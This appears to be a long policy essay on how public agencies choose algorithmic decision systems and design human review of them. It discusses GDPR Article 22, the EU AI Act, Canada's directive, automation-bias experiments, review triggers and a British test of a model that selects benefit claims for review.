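With two options, the panel can take a vote. It could also ask each member for an exchange rate and take the median, the middle answer. Suppose five members write 1, 1, 1.5, 2.5 and 3. The median is 1.5 and the average is 1.8, so the panel would choose the interpretable model with either measure. If the last member exaggerates and writes 10, the average rises to 3.2 and the panel would choose the points system if it used the average, but the median stays at 1.5.

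A simple majority can outvote the people with most to lose. Suppose the interpretable model wins by 14 votes to 11, but only five of the 13 applicants and tenants support it. The office could require a majority of the applicants and tenants as well as a majority of the panel. Neither system would then pass, so the rule needs a fallback. Keeping the queue would be a poor fallback, because both systems dominate it. Sending the choice to the elected council, with both sets of votes and the applicants' reasons, would be better. The council could still side with the majority, but would have to do so openly.

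Officials often prefer to leave unclear whether the result binds the agency. Lee and colleagues distinguish between closed design, in which an institution consults nobody; mediated participation, in which people's views inform the designers; and direct participation, in which people's choices go straight into the algorithm. Views gathered through mediated participation are easy to ignore. Direct participation gives people the most power, but an unelected panel has a weak claim to overrule a council that voters can remove.

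A reasonable compromise is for the agency to promise in advance that it will either follow the panel or publish its reasons for refusing within, say, 60 days. Somebody outside the agency should check that it keeps the promise, which is the purpose of the enforcement condition. The agency can still ignore the panel, but its refusal becomes public and councillors have something specific to question.

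### Costs and bad choices

Participation takes time from people who often have little of it. The food project lasted a year, and eight of its 23 initial participants dropped out, mostly after the first session. Participants were paid only $10 an hour, but the researchers' time must have cost far more. Still, first asking a panel of Amsterdam's residents whether they wanted Smart Check could have been cheap compared with the Smart Check project.

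The effort put into deliberation should match the stakes. An agency needs a full panel to decide whether to score welfare applicants, but not to move a button on a form. Lee and colleagues consider closed design appropriate where everyone accepts the goal, such as simply minimising volunteers' driving time. Once a panel has settled a policy, managers can apply it while the facts stay roughly the same.

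A fair process can still choose badly, as the Dutch parliament did when it passed the childcare allowance law despite a warning about hardship. If the choice is like a bet between acceptable options, neither choice is a mistake. But a panel can be wrong about facts, for example by believing that the error gap will shrink with use. The housing office should therefore ask the panel, before it votes, to name the results that would reopen the question, such as a gap of more than six points in the first year.

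## What human oversight rules require and what reviewers achieve

Once the housing office has chosen a system, caseworkers apply it to particular families. The system may rank a father too low for a home because the records still show the job he lost last week. Many laws try to protect people like him through human oversight, in which a person reviews the system's output in a particular case and has the power to change it.

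### Four reasons to involve a person

Agencies involve people in automated decisions for at least four reasons. A reviewer may catch errors, such as the out-of-date job record. A reviewer may also notice an exceptional case, where the data are right but the rule fits badly, such as someone who was out of work because of maternity leave. Somebody should be accountable for the decision. And a person who is about to lose their home may deserve a hearing from another person, whatever the result.

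Each reason for human oversight needs its own evidence. If experiments show that reviewers miss most errors, that is a good argument against relying on them for quality control, but it doesn't show that caseworkers can't recognise hardship. Green cites research in which people found evaluation by an algorithm dehumanising, and a more accurate algorithm might not change that. An agency also can't excuse an inaccurate system on the grounds that its staff listen to people respectfully.

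The reasons for human review can also conflict with each other. Suppose a system is right in 95% of cases, but only 94% when staff can override it. Out of 10,000 people, 100 more then get a wrong decision. The agency should remove the staff if accuracy is the only reason for review, but if having a human decide also shows people respect, it has to weigh that respect against the extra errors.

### GDPR Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

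Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. Law & More's *Automated decision-making* lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented to it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention. A public body will usually need the exception for decisions authorised by law, and that law must provide its own safeguards.

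The word "solely" leaves a gap because an agency can say that its decisions aren't solely automated if an official approves every result, even if the official never disagrees with the system. According to British guidance quoted by Green, a decision does not escape Article 22 "just because a human has 'rubber-stamped' it". It is less clear how Article 22 applies to officials who read the file but have little freedom to depart from the system's advice, like the caseworkers at the Swedish employment service.

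The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the gap in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA scores how likely people are to repay, and lenders use the scores when deciding whether to offer credit. Lenders consider other factors too, but they usually refuse people with low scores, according to *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen (CJEU)*. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily. By the same reasoning, Article 22 could apply to a risk score that one public body calculates and another nearly always follows, even if an official signs the decision letter.

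It can be hard to show that officials rely heavily on a score. If they agree with 98 out of 100 recommendations, they may be approving them without thought, or the recommendations may be good. An agency could find out by giving officials some of the same files without the score and comparing their decisions.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems whether or not a person makes the final decision. Article 14, as adopted in 2024, requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

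Article 14 covers risks to fundamental rights as well as inaccuracy. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that this makes automation bias hard to prove, because there may be no agreed correct result to compare the overseer's decision with. For example, the supplier of a welfare model might have designed it to flag the same share of each group, while the agency cares about false positive rates. An overseer who accepts the model's flags is then right by the supplier's measure but wrong by the agency's. According to the paper, expert testimony is for now the only workable way to prove automation bias.

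Most of these systems don't have to comply yet. National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The Act's list of these systems covers employment, education, law enforcement and eligibility for public benefits. For AI built into products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028, according to Shumaker's *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI*. Until those dates, the GDPR remains the main EU-wide rule on human intervention in these decisions.

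### Canada's directive

Canada's federal government uses a scored questionnaire to assign each automated decision system to one of four impact levels. Under the 2023 wording of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a system may decide alone at the two lower levels, where the effects are usually short-term and reversible. At the two higher levels, a human must make the final decision, and people must also intervene at specific points in the process.

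Adding a reviewer doesn't exempt a Canadian department from the directive. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the directive also covers partial automation, such as a score or summary that an officer sees before deciding. Departments therefore have less reason than they would under Article 22 to add a reviewer who merely approves results.

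But the directive does not cover programs that apply straightforward legal criteria without replacing anyone's judgement. A program that refuses benefits after six months of unemployment might therefore be exempt. The exemption makes sense if the only worry is that a model will predict badly, but people with unusual histories may need a reviewer most when the rule is rigid.

The government amended the directive in June 2025, and the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* says the changes strengthened senior officials' accountability and improved testing and monitoring. The government's draft *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) had proposed that departments record when staff override a system and use these records to find problems. This is sensible, because a department without such records can't tell whether its reviewers change any decisions.

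### Green's survey of 41 policies

Green collected 41 documents on human oversight of government algorithms, including laws, bills, official guidance, court rulings and manuals for risk assessment tools. He sorted them into three types.

| Type of policy | Documents | Example | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricts "solely" automated decisions | 20 | GDPR Article 22 | An agency can avoid it by adding a nominal reviewer |
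| Emphasises human discretion | 14 | Canada's directive | People are bad at judging when to override |
| Requires "meaningful" human input | 7 | Washington State's law on facial recognition | No document defines "meaningful" precisely, and its usual ingredients don't work or are very hard to achieve |

Twelve of the policies that restrict solely automated decisions let people request human intervention afterwards. By then the decision may already have harmed them, and many people won't know they can ask.

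Most of the evidence in Green's review is about discretion. London police who checked the matches of a live facial recognition system trusted it too much, judging three times as many matches correct as really were. American judges do depart from risk scores, but often to detain people whom the tool recommended releasing. Their overrides have also increased racial disparities, because they have treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

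"Meaningful" oversight usually means that reviewers can override the system, understand it and consider all the relevant information. Judges can already override the systems they use. In several studies, explanations meant to help people understand a system made them trust its wrong recommendations more. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. Risk scores can also influence people who don't simply follow them. In simulated cases, judges, law students and laypeople gave risk more weight relative to other considerations after seeing a score. A score can therefore change how officials balance the values in a case, as well as what they believe about the facts.

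Green sees a deeper problem in how agencies adopt algorithms because they predict better than staff, then ask the same staff to check the predictions. Checking can be harder than predicting, especially if the reviewer can't see how the system reached its result.

### When an override improves the decision

Reviewers can catch many errors and still make decisions worse overall. Suppose a system gives yes-or-no advice on 1,000 cases and is wrong in 100 of them. If a reviewer overrides 60 of the 100 wrong recommendations and 90 of the 900 right ones, the number of errors rises from 100 to 130.

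Let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong ones that the reviewer overrides, and *s* the share of right ones that the reviewer overrides. The share of correct decisions then changes by:

*e* × *c* − (1 − *e*) × *s*

Review increases accuracy only if *c*/*s* is greater than (1 − *e*)/*e*. The reviewer in the example is six times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one, but this ratio would have to be more than nine for review to increase accuracy. If 30% of the recommendations were wrong, a ratio above about 2.3 would be enough.

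A bad system is therefore the easiest to improve on. Green replies that an agency expecting many overrides should fix the algorithm or stop using it. He is right about errors that engineers can correct, but some errors occur because the database lacks facts that the caseworker learns by telephone. The formula also counts all errors equally, but an agency might accept 90 short delays to prevent 60 evictions.

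### Automation bias and selective adherence

Reviewers who follow a system's advice too readily make omission errors, where they miss a problem because the system gave no warning, and commission errors, where they act on wrong advice despite evidence against it. The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, where people ignore a system, often after seeing it make a mistake.

Whether reviewers rely too much or too little on an algorithm may depend on the task. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) notes that much of the evidence for automation bias comes from aircraft cockpits and medical diagnosis, where a person could in principle find the right answer. In most studies of algorithm aversion, people predict future events, such as whether a defendant will be rearrested. Public agencies do both kinds of task. A caseworker may have to check whether an applicant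 already has a home and also predict whether they will fall behind on the rent next year.

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, cites Dutch experiments by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. Some learned that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. They did not follow the algorithm more than the expert, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc interpret as a lack of automation bias. The test is narrow, because people who defer too much to both kinds of advice would produce the same result.

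Alon-Barkat and Busuioc then varied the teacher's ethnic background to test for selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether an algorithm or a person had made the prediction. This pattern did not appear in a later experiment with 1,345 civil servants. That experiment took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, which may have made officials more alert to discrimination. The civil servants' training or experience could also explain the difference, since the earlier participants were ordinary citizens.

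*'Just like I thought'* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) similarly found, in an experiment with a mock predictive policing system, that Dutch police officers followed recommendations that agreed with their own professional judgement, and that explanations did not affect their trust. Officers who behave this way could correct a faulty system when their judgement is sound, but they would also ignore a fair system that contradicted their prejudices.

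### Caseworkers who saw the wrong scores

The best evidence in favour of reviewers comes from real decisions in Allegheny County. After the county launched its child welfare screening tool, it discovered that a fault had given the model some wrong inputs. For example, database queries sometimes returned a zero when they should have found a record. Call screeners therefore saw some miscalculated scores.

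De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with the screeners' decisions. Screeners changed their behaviour after the launch, so they weren't ignoring the tool, but they were less likely to follow its recommendation when the score was wrong. This was true even for the highest scores, where they needed a supervisor's approval to decide against an investigation. The tool did not significantly change racial or economic disparities in decisions.

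The screeners heard the caller's allegation and could look up the family's records themselves, so they could find a record the model had missed. A reviewer who sees only the score and a list of the factors behind it has no independent information to check the score against.

The result has limits. Most of the wrong scores were close to the correct ones, and the errors weren't assigned at random, so cases with wrong scores may have differed in other ways. "Wrong" also meant only that a score differed from the model's intended output, which could itself be a poor guide to whether a child was in danger. The study therefore shows that screeners could often get round a computing fault, but not that they could tell when a properly calculated score was misleading. Screeners were less likely to follow wrong scores than right ones, so *c* is greater than *s*, but that isn't enough to show that overrides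 improved decisions overall.

### Professionals advised by a discriminatory system

Gaudeul and colleagues, most of whom work at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether reviewers would stop discrimination. They recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional made 12 choices between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were 528 real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock and decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if they picked someone who had done well.

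About a third of the professionals worked alone, a third got advice from a "fair" AI that did not use gender or nationality, and a third got advice from a "generic" AI that used both. The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

Participants followed the two systems equally often, but neither closely. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The advice still affected their choices. Professionals working alone favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI, while the generic AI led participants to discriminate against women and Italians.

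The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination. The experiment supports this, but reviewers probably still reduced the generic AI's bias, because they mostly ignored it and it would have favoured men much more strongly if it had decided alone. They would have reduced the benefits of the fair AI in the same way.

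Gaudeul and colleagues also conclude that participants overrode the fair AI to favour the kinds of people they preferred. But participants' preferences affected their choices about as much when they had advice from either AI as when they had none.

Participants earned money for choosing productive applicants and nothing for treating applicants equally, so the experiment is a better guide to managers who use AI to pursue their employer's goals than to inspectors whose job is to prevent discrimination. In follow-up interviews, 13 participants said they saw themselves as representing their employer and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the system. An agency could provide that guidance, but an individual reviewer would still struggle to notice a statistical bias. Someone who sees 12 pairs of applicants can't tell that a system favours men slightly too often, though analysts can see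 this from the totals.

### Who takes the blame

Green also argues that oversight rules legitimise flawed systems. An agency can praise an algorithm for being more objective than its staff and, when critics object, reply that staff make the final decision. Austria's employment service called its tool precise and objective, but also only a "second opinion". The British government defended its visa algorithm similarly, according to *When is a decision automated*.

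The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS scores in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld the sentence of a defendant named Loomis because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences. The court could answer that a score may change the sentence in a close case but not in a clear one. That would be consistent, but judges would need to know which cases were close before they saw the score.

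Front-line staff can also be blamed for decisions made above them. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the system's suppliers blamed the officers who had used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers had a real chance to prevent the arrest, because a detective who distrusted every match would nearly always have been right. But they hadn't chosen to buy the system, and disciplining them didn't make its matches more reliable.

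### Institutional oversight in two stages

Green would move the main safeguard from the individual reviewer to the institution. Under institutional oversight, an agency would have to justify a system as a whole and get public approval before using it.

In the first stage, the agency publishes a report on whether the algorithm should be used in the decision at all. It first checks whether the use should be banned outright, as Green thinks police facial recognition should be. It then considers how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. To count as trustworthy, an algorithm must pass rigorous tests of accuracy and fairness and be open to inspection, and the standard is higher where mistakes do more harm.

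| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm decides, alone or with limited supervision | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit |
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |

If people will make decisions with the algorithm's help, the agency must also test how well they decide with it. Green suggests quick experiments with laypeople, followed by laboratory tests with the officials who would use the system. The housing office could give caseworkers past applications, show the system's advice to half of the caseworkers, and compare the two groups' decisions. After launch, the office would keep monitoring overrides for problems such as racial disparities.

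In the second stage, the public or an elected body reviews the report and can reject the system. Green models this stage on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. The council discusses each department's report at a public meeting and then votes. National agencies could instead publish a proposal, invite comments and explain how the final version responds to them.

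This is a better safeguard than a reviewer against faults that affect every case, such as a biased model or an unlawful purpose. But public approval can also create false confidence. SyRI had a basis in Dutch law, and the ethical reviewers of Allegheny's tool supported it.

Green also puts the burden of proof only on the algorithm and defaults to human decisions in doubtful cases, but in Amsterdam the human process was also biased. A fairer rule would require an agency to publish the same types of error rates for its current process as for the proposed system. Institutional oversight doesn't replace individual review either, because a council approving a housing model can't notice that one applicant lost his job last week.

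### What reviewers can be expected to do

The evidence supports using reviewers to catch errors when they have information the system lacks and the authority to act on it. The Allegheny screeners had both, though in some cases they needed a supervisor's approval. The evidence is much weaker for asking reviewers to second-guess a prediction using the same data as the model, or to detect discrimination between groups one case at a time. Agencies should have analysts check for that kind of discrimination instead.

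The experiments provide less evidence about exceptional circumstances, because researchers usually compare participants' choices with a known result, and there may be none for whether a rule should apply. The main argument for review here is that nobody can foresee every case when writing a rule. Review works only if reviewers may depart from the rule and consider new facts. Dutch officials handled the childcare cases without a usable hardship clause, and South Africa's appeal rules didn't let applicants submit new evidence. Even reviewers with enough freedom may show more sympathy to some groups than to others, so an agency should compare the exceptions they grant across groups.

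A reviewer can be responsible for a decision only if they had the time, information and authority to make a different one. When an official approves 200 recommendations a day, the managers who set that pace are responsible for those approvals, not the official. The managers also remain responsible for choosing the system, even when the reviewer does a good job.

Officials must have contact with a person to show them respect. An official who approves a refusal without contacting the applicant may satisfy a rule about human involvement, but the applicant never learns that anyone considered their case. In the British benefits survey, the offer of an appeal had no clear effect on preferences, but a hypothetical appeal is different from talking to the official who is about to decide your case.

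## Designing human review for cases where values conflict

Under the revised benefits rule from the earlier example, an applicant may be unemployed for up to six months, not counting maternity leave. The rule still includes the four months a man spent nursing his father, so the program counts nine months and refuses him. His data are right and the program has applied the rule correctly. But the agency added the exception for maternity leave to treat applicants fairly, and refusing him seems unfair for much the same reason that counting maternity leave would be.

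A caseworker who notices this could go through six steps:

1. **Check the facts.** The caseworker confirms the dates and asks for a letter from the father's doctor.
2. **Name the rule's purpose and the value at risk.** Suppose the limit reserves the benefit for people with recent ties to work. Apart from the months of care, he has been out of work for five months, so paying him fits that purpose.
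3. **Find out whether the law allows an exception.** If it doesn't, the case has to go higher.
4. **Choose the smallest change that protects the value.** Leaving out the four months is enough, so there is no need to waive the limit.
5. **Test the reason on other people.** The caseworker asks whether a woman who had nursed her brother would get the same answer.
6. **Decide or pass the case on, and write down why.**

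The written reason can be short: "I left out four months of full-time care for his father, confirmed by a doctor. The same should apply to anyone who cared full time for a close relative." Writing this takes longer than ticking a box marked "exceptional circumstances", but unlike a tick, it helps the colleague who gets the next carer's file.

### Five ways to select cases

These steps might take half an hour, so an agency can't follow them for every application. It needs triggers that select the cases for review.

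| Trigger | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Low model confidence | Borderline predictions | Confident results from a rule that fits the person badly |
| Severe consequences | Cases where a mistake would do most harm | Small losses that affect many people |
| Disagreement between system and caseworker | Cases where the caseworker knows something the system doesn't take into account | Cases where both apply the same bad rule |
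| Request by the decision subject | Facts and hardship that only the person knows about | People who don't know they can ask, or are afraid to |
| Random sampling | Kinds of error that nobody suspected | Most individual errors |

A request for review is the most direct way to find someone like the carer, because he knows about the four months and the program has no information about them. The agency can make requests easier by adding a question to the form, such as "Is there anything about your situation that we haven't asked about?" Some people will still say nothing, so severe outcomes such as eviction should trigger a review without a request.

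Random sampling helps few of the people whose cases are wrong, but it shows the agency how well the other triggers work. In an audit published in June 2026, auditors drew a stratified random sample of 225 people whom the US Social Security Administration had considered for sanctions and found errors in 168 of the cases, according to Empire Justice Center's *OIG Audit of Reviewed Administrative Sanction Cases*. The referrals dated from 2017 to 2022, so the findings came years too late for many of these people. An agency that sampled every month could act sooner.

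### Why confidence misses value conflicts

Low confidence is the easiest trigger to automate. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) describes a version with two thresholds, in which the system accepts cases with a high probability, rejects those with a low one and sends the middle to people. Another version uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If a model gives an outcome the probability *p*, its entropy is:

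H = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

Entropy is 0 when the model is certain and reaches its maximum of 1 when *p* is 50%. A threshold of 0.88 would send predictions between roughly 30% and 70% to a person.

The carer's case would never reach that person, because the program correctly records, with high confidence, that he has been out of work for nine months. The confidence score measures how likely a fact is to be correct, whereas the caseworker doubts whether that fact should decide the case. Other cases would reach the reviewer without involving any conflict between values, such as when the system has low confidence about which of two addresses is current and a phone call settles the matter.

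Sending cases to human review when a model is unsure can also create a conflict between values. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unequal Uncertainty* that models tend to be less certain about groups that are rare in their training data. Suppose a housing model is unsure about 10% of long-settled applicants and 25% of recent arrivals, and review takes six weeks. Recent arrivals would face that delay two and a half times as often, even though the confidence threshold is the same for everyone.

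Using hypothetical cases about credit and reoffending, Sargeant and colleagues compare withholding an uncertain prediction, so that the official decides unaided, with showing it alongside a yellow warning flag. They argue that both could amount to unlawful discrimination under British law, but that the flag is easier to defend because the official still has the model's prediction in every case. They leave open whether the flag improves decisions. They also point out a limit of any confidence trigger for predictions of future events: the official can't observe the future either. Sending such a case to a person makes most sense when the person can learn something new, for instance by talking to the applicant.

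### Reviewing every case or a tenth of them

As an example with invented figures, suppose an agency makes 10,000 decisions, 500 of them wrong, and has 500 hours for review. In that time, reviewers could spend three minutes on every case or thirty minutes on a selected tenth.

| | Three minutes on all 10,000 | Thirty minutes on a selected 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors among the reviewed cases | 500 | 300 (60% of the total) |
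| Share of those errors that reviewers catch | 20% | 70% |
| Errors caught | 100 | 210 |

Selection does better if the selected tenth contains more than about 29% of the 500 errors, because careful review catches 70% of the errors in that tenth, which would then be more than 100. A random tenth would contain about 10% of the errors, and reviewers would catch only about 35.

Reviewers also overturn some correct decisions. If the quick reviewers wrongly changed 1% of the 9,500 correct decisions, they would add 95 errors, almost as many as the 100 they caught. If the careful reviewers wrongly changed 5% of the 700 correct decisions in the tenth of cases they review, they would add only 35 errors.

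The agency can't know *x* without looking at cases it didn't select. If it carefully reviewed 900 random cases from the other 9,000, it would expect to find about 14 errors if its triggers worked as well as in the table, and about 25 if they only broke even. This review would take another 450 hours, so the agency would probably have to build up the sample over several rounds.

Counting errors also gives each one equal weight. If a tenth of cases, selected for severe consequences, contained only 25% of the errors, careful review would catch about 88 errors, fewer than quick review. Careful review could still be the better choice if the people affected by those errors would otherwise have lost their homes.

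These calculations assume that the agency has the staff it planned for. In New Zealand, the Ministry of Social Development (MSD) wrongly suspended some people's benefits during new annual checks. MSD's *Findings of review into suspension of some payments* (2026) attributes this to a gap in the legislation and a backlog that arose because the ministry had underestimated the work. An agency can reduce the harm from a backlog by continuing to pay people until someone reviews their case. That costs money when a claim turns out to be wrong, but the agency can often recover an overpayment, whereas a late payment may not undo an eviction.

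### Judging before or after seeing the advice

Reviewers who see the system's advice first tend to stay close to it. In an online experiment with 312 people, reported in *Bias by Necessity* (2026), participants estimated a quantity and saw a misleading number either before or after the relevant information. Their average estimate lay 51% of the way from the misleading number to the truth when they saw that number first, and 68% when they saw it afterwards. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that pathologists gave an AI's assessment about half the weight in their final judgement, and that it influenced them more under time pressure, which is another reason to distrust three-minute reviews.

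Asking reviewers to judge first has the opposite drawback, because they then stick to their own view. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary AI advice with a method in which a person and the AI decide separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they don't, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. The study simulated this with more than 41,000 human judgements from ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrest.

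The separate judgements were more accurate in all ten datasets, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points. People who disagreed with correct advice adopted it only 34% of the time, while the second person chose the AI's answer in 71% of such cases. The method did worse when the AI was wrong, because the second person rejected its answer only 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people who had received the advice. The method was more accurate overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases, so an agency with a poor system should not expect the same gain.

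The method also takes more work. The first person and the AI disagreed in about a third of cases, and each disagreement needs another reviewer. At half an hour per judgement, the 500 hours in the example would cover about 750 cases instead of 1,000.

*When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) lists an option that takes fewer resources, in which the person decides first and consults the AI only if unsure. But someone who is confidently wrong would never see the advice that could correct them. When a trigger has already selected a case, a better compromise is for the reviewer to read the file, write down a provisional decision, and then look at the system's recommendation and record any change of mind. The reviewer should have the underlying records from the start, since only the score and the recommendation need to be withheld until the provisional decision is written down.

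Every task in Berger and colleagues' datasets had a right answer. When two reviewers disagree about a question of values, such as whether care for a parent should count like maternity leave, a third opinion settles that case but doesn't establish how to decide the next one.

### What the reviewer may change and when a case goes higher

A reviewer should at least be able to correct data, ask for more evidence, postpone a harmful step and grant exceptions that the law allows. An agency can also set stricter limits on making a result harsher than on making it more lenient. *AllotNet* (2026) presents a model for allocating humanitarian aid that can put households in a queue for human review but can never reject one. An agency could apply the same idea to its staff by letting one reviewer make a result more lenient but requiring a colleague's agreement to make it harsher. This rule would have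 limited the American judges who overrode risk scores to detain people.

Leniency does more harm when the benefit is scarce. If a reviewer moves one family up a housing list, another family waits longer, and nobody has heard that family's case. For such decisions, both kinds of override should need a second signature.

A case should go higher in four situations:

- The law leaves no room for the exception that the reviewer thinks is right.
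- Two reviewers agree on the facts and disagree about which value should prevail.
- The harm would be severe and hard to reverse.
- The same problem probably affects many other people.

*When AI Should Not Decide* (2026), a study of automated job interviews, warns that a system that declines to decide a case may only move the uncertainty elsewhere. Somebody has to be responsible for getting more evidence and reassessing the case. In the carer's case, the caseworker could send a one-page question to a named policy manager, who would have ten working days to answer, and the agency could pay the carer in the meantime. The manager would answer the general question of whether full-time care counts, and the caseworker would apply the answer.

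### Inconsistent mercy

Discretion lets some reviewers be more lenient than others. Suppose two caseworkers each handle 100 similar hardship cases, and one grants 30 exceptions while the other grants ten. An applicant's chance then depends heavily on which caseworker gets the file. The agency can check whether the two really judge cases differently by giving both the same 50 files. It can also circulate short, anonymous summaries of past exceptions for staff to compare with new cases.

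When some caseworkers grant more exceptions than others, an agency could respond by ending exceptions altogether. Suppose the more lenient of two caseworkers grants exceptions to 30 of 100 applicants. If the benefit isn't scarce, ending exceptions would make those 30 worse off without helping the 70 who were refused, so the agency should first check whether the stricter caseworker has been refusing people who deserved an exception. Ending exceptions is easier to defend if they mostly go to people who write persuasive letters or resemble the staff, because reviewers would then be adding a bias that the rule alone didn't have.

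Fairness to earlier applicants can require reopening old cases. The *PIP administrative exercise for MM completion report* describes how Britain's Department for Work and Pensions looked again at past claims for a disability benefit, including some it had refused, after a tribunal judgment about social support. An agency that decides to count full-time care should likewise search for carers it has already turned away. It can use the written reasons to find them, but these exist only for cases that somebody reviewed.

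### When overrides should change the rule

If reviewers keep making the same exception, the rule is probably wrong. Suppose they override the program 120 times in three months, and 45 of the overrides concern people who were caring for a relative. The agency should change the rule for carers, because those who never reach a reviewer are still losing the benefit. But if one caseworker made 40 of those 45 overrides, a manager should read the files before the agency changes the rule. If the other 75 overrides have 60 different reasons, no new rule would cover them, which is a good reason to let reviewers keep their discretion.

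Frequent overrides are evidence against a rule, but they don't prove it wrong, because reviewers can share a mistaken view. A manager should also read some cases in which reviewers did not override the result. If a statute sets the limit, only the legislature can change it, so the agency's duty is to report the pattern of overrides.

Waiting to correct mistakes is expensive. Guidance on averaging carers' irregular earnings misstated British law from April 2015 until September 2025. According to Parallel Parliament's *Independent Review of Carer's Allowance Overpayments* (2026), the government now expects to review more than 200,000 cases and may reduce, cancel or refund the debts of about 25,000 carers, at a cost of £75 million.

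Agencies can also review a system's rules without waiting for overrides. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) tests a hypothetical policy for allocating donated kidneys, in which auditors mark each rule a model has learned as one to follow, reverse or leave to people. Of the 20,181 kidney cases that the models had originally decided, the audit moved 2,710 to people. Such an audit can correct thousands of cases at once, but only when auditors can recognise the problem from the rule itself.

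### The British test of a model that selects claims

IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (19 November 2026) reports that the DWP is testing an AI model to identify which claims for Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, should go to human review. These Targeted Case Reviews look for overpayments, underpayments and fraud. The article says that staff will make all decisions. Researchers warned that the model could disadvantage some claimants.

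On 9 October, the MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, what share of the referrals staff had upheld, and how the rates differed by protected characteristic. UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) records the department's reply of 22 October, which gave none of the figures and said that it does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". The reply is compatible with the test, because a review is not a fraud investigation. But a review can uncover suspected fraud, so the word "directly" leaves open the possibility that the models lead to fraud investigations indirectly.

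The promise that staff will decide the result of a review doesn't remove the burden of being reviewed, which falls mostly on people who have done nothing wrong. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) reports that the department found errors in 20% of the claims it reviewed in 2024–25, against an expected 24%. The other four in five claims were correct. In Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026), a disabled woman says the department destroyed her life by repeatedly reviewing her claim although it knew of her history of suicidal thoughts. That is one person's account, but it is a strong reason to apply the severity trigger before the department contacts a claimant, as well as before it stops a payment.

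The burden of the reviews is also the best argument for the model. Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026), in *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, expect the reviews to reach millions of claimants. At the 2024–25 rate of 20%, a million reviews would find 200,000 incorrect claims, and the other 800,000 people reviewed would have correct ones. If a model raised the rate to 30%, staff could find the same 200,000 with about 667,000 reviews, sparing some 333,000 people with correct claims. The department's earlier model, which flags risky requests for advance payments, was about three times as good as a control group at finding them, according to Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits*. But its effect was small: staff rejected around 7,000 of the requests it identified, which saved less than £5 million over three years, according to Civil Service World's *What is the cost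 of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*

Whether claimants gain also depends on which errors the model is trained to detect. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) puts underpayments caused by official error at £1.2 billion in 2025–26, and the amount claimants missed through their own errors at another £3.7 billion. A model trained only on overpayments would probably find little of this money.

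The same audit suggests that reviewers should start by checking the department's own records, before they ask a claimant for anything. The department overpaid an estimated £62 million because it didn't take account of people's income from other benefits, and it sometimes blames claimants for such errors even though its records show the income. Reviewers should also keep paying claimants during the review unless they have a specific reason to stop. According to Big Issue, an official told MPs in January 2024 that the department used to suspend payments automatically when its system flagged a claim, but dropped the practice after complaints from claimants and elected representatives.

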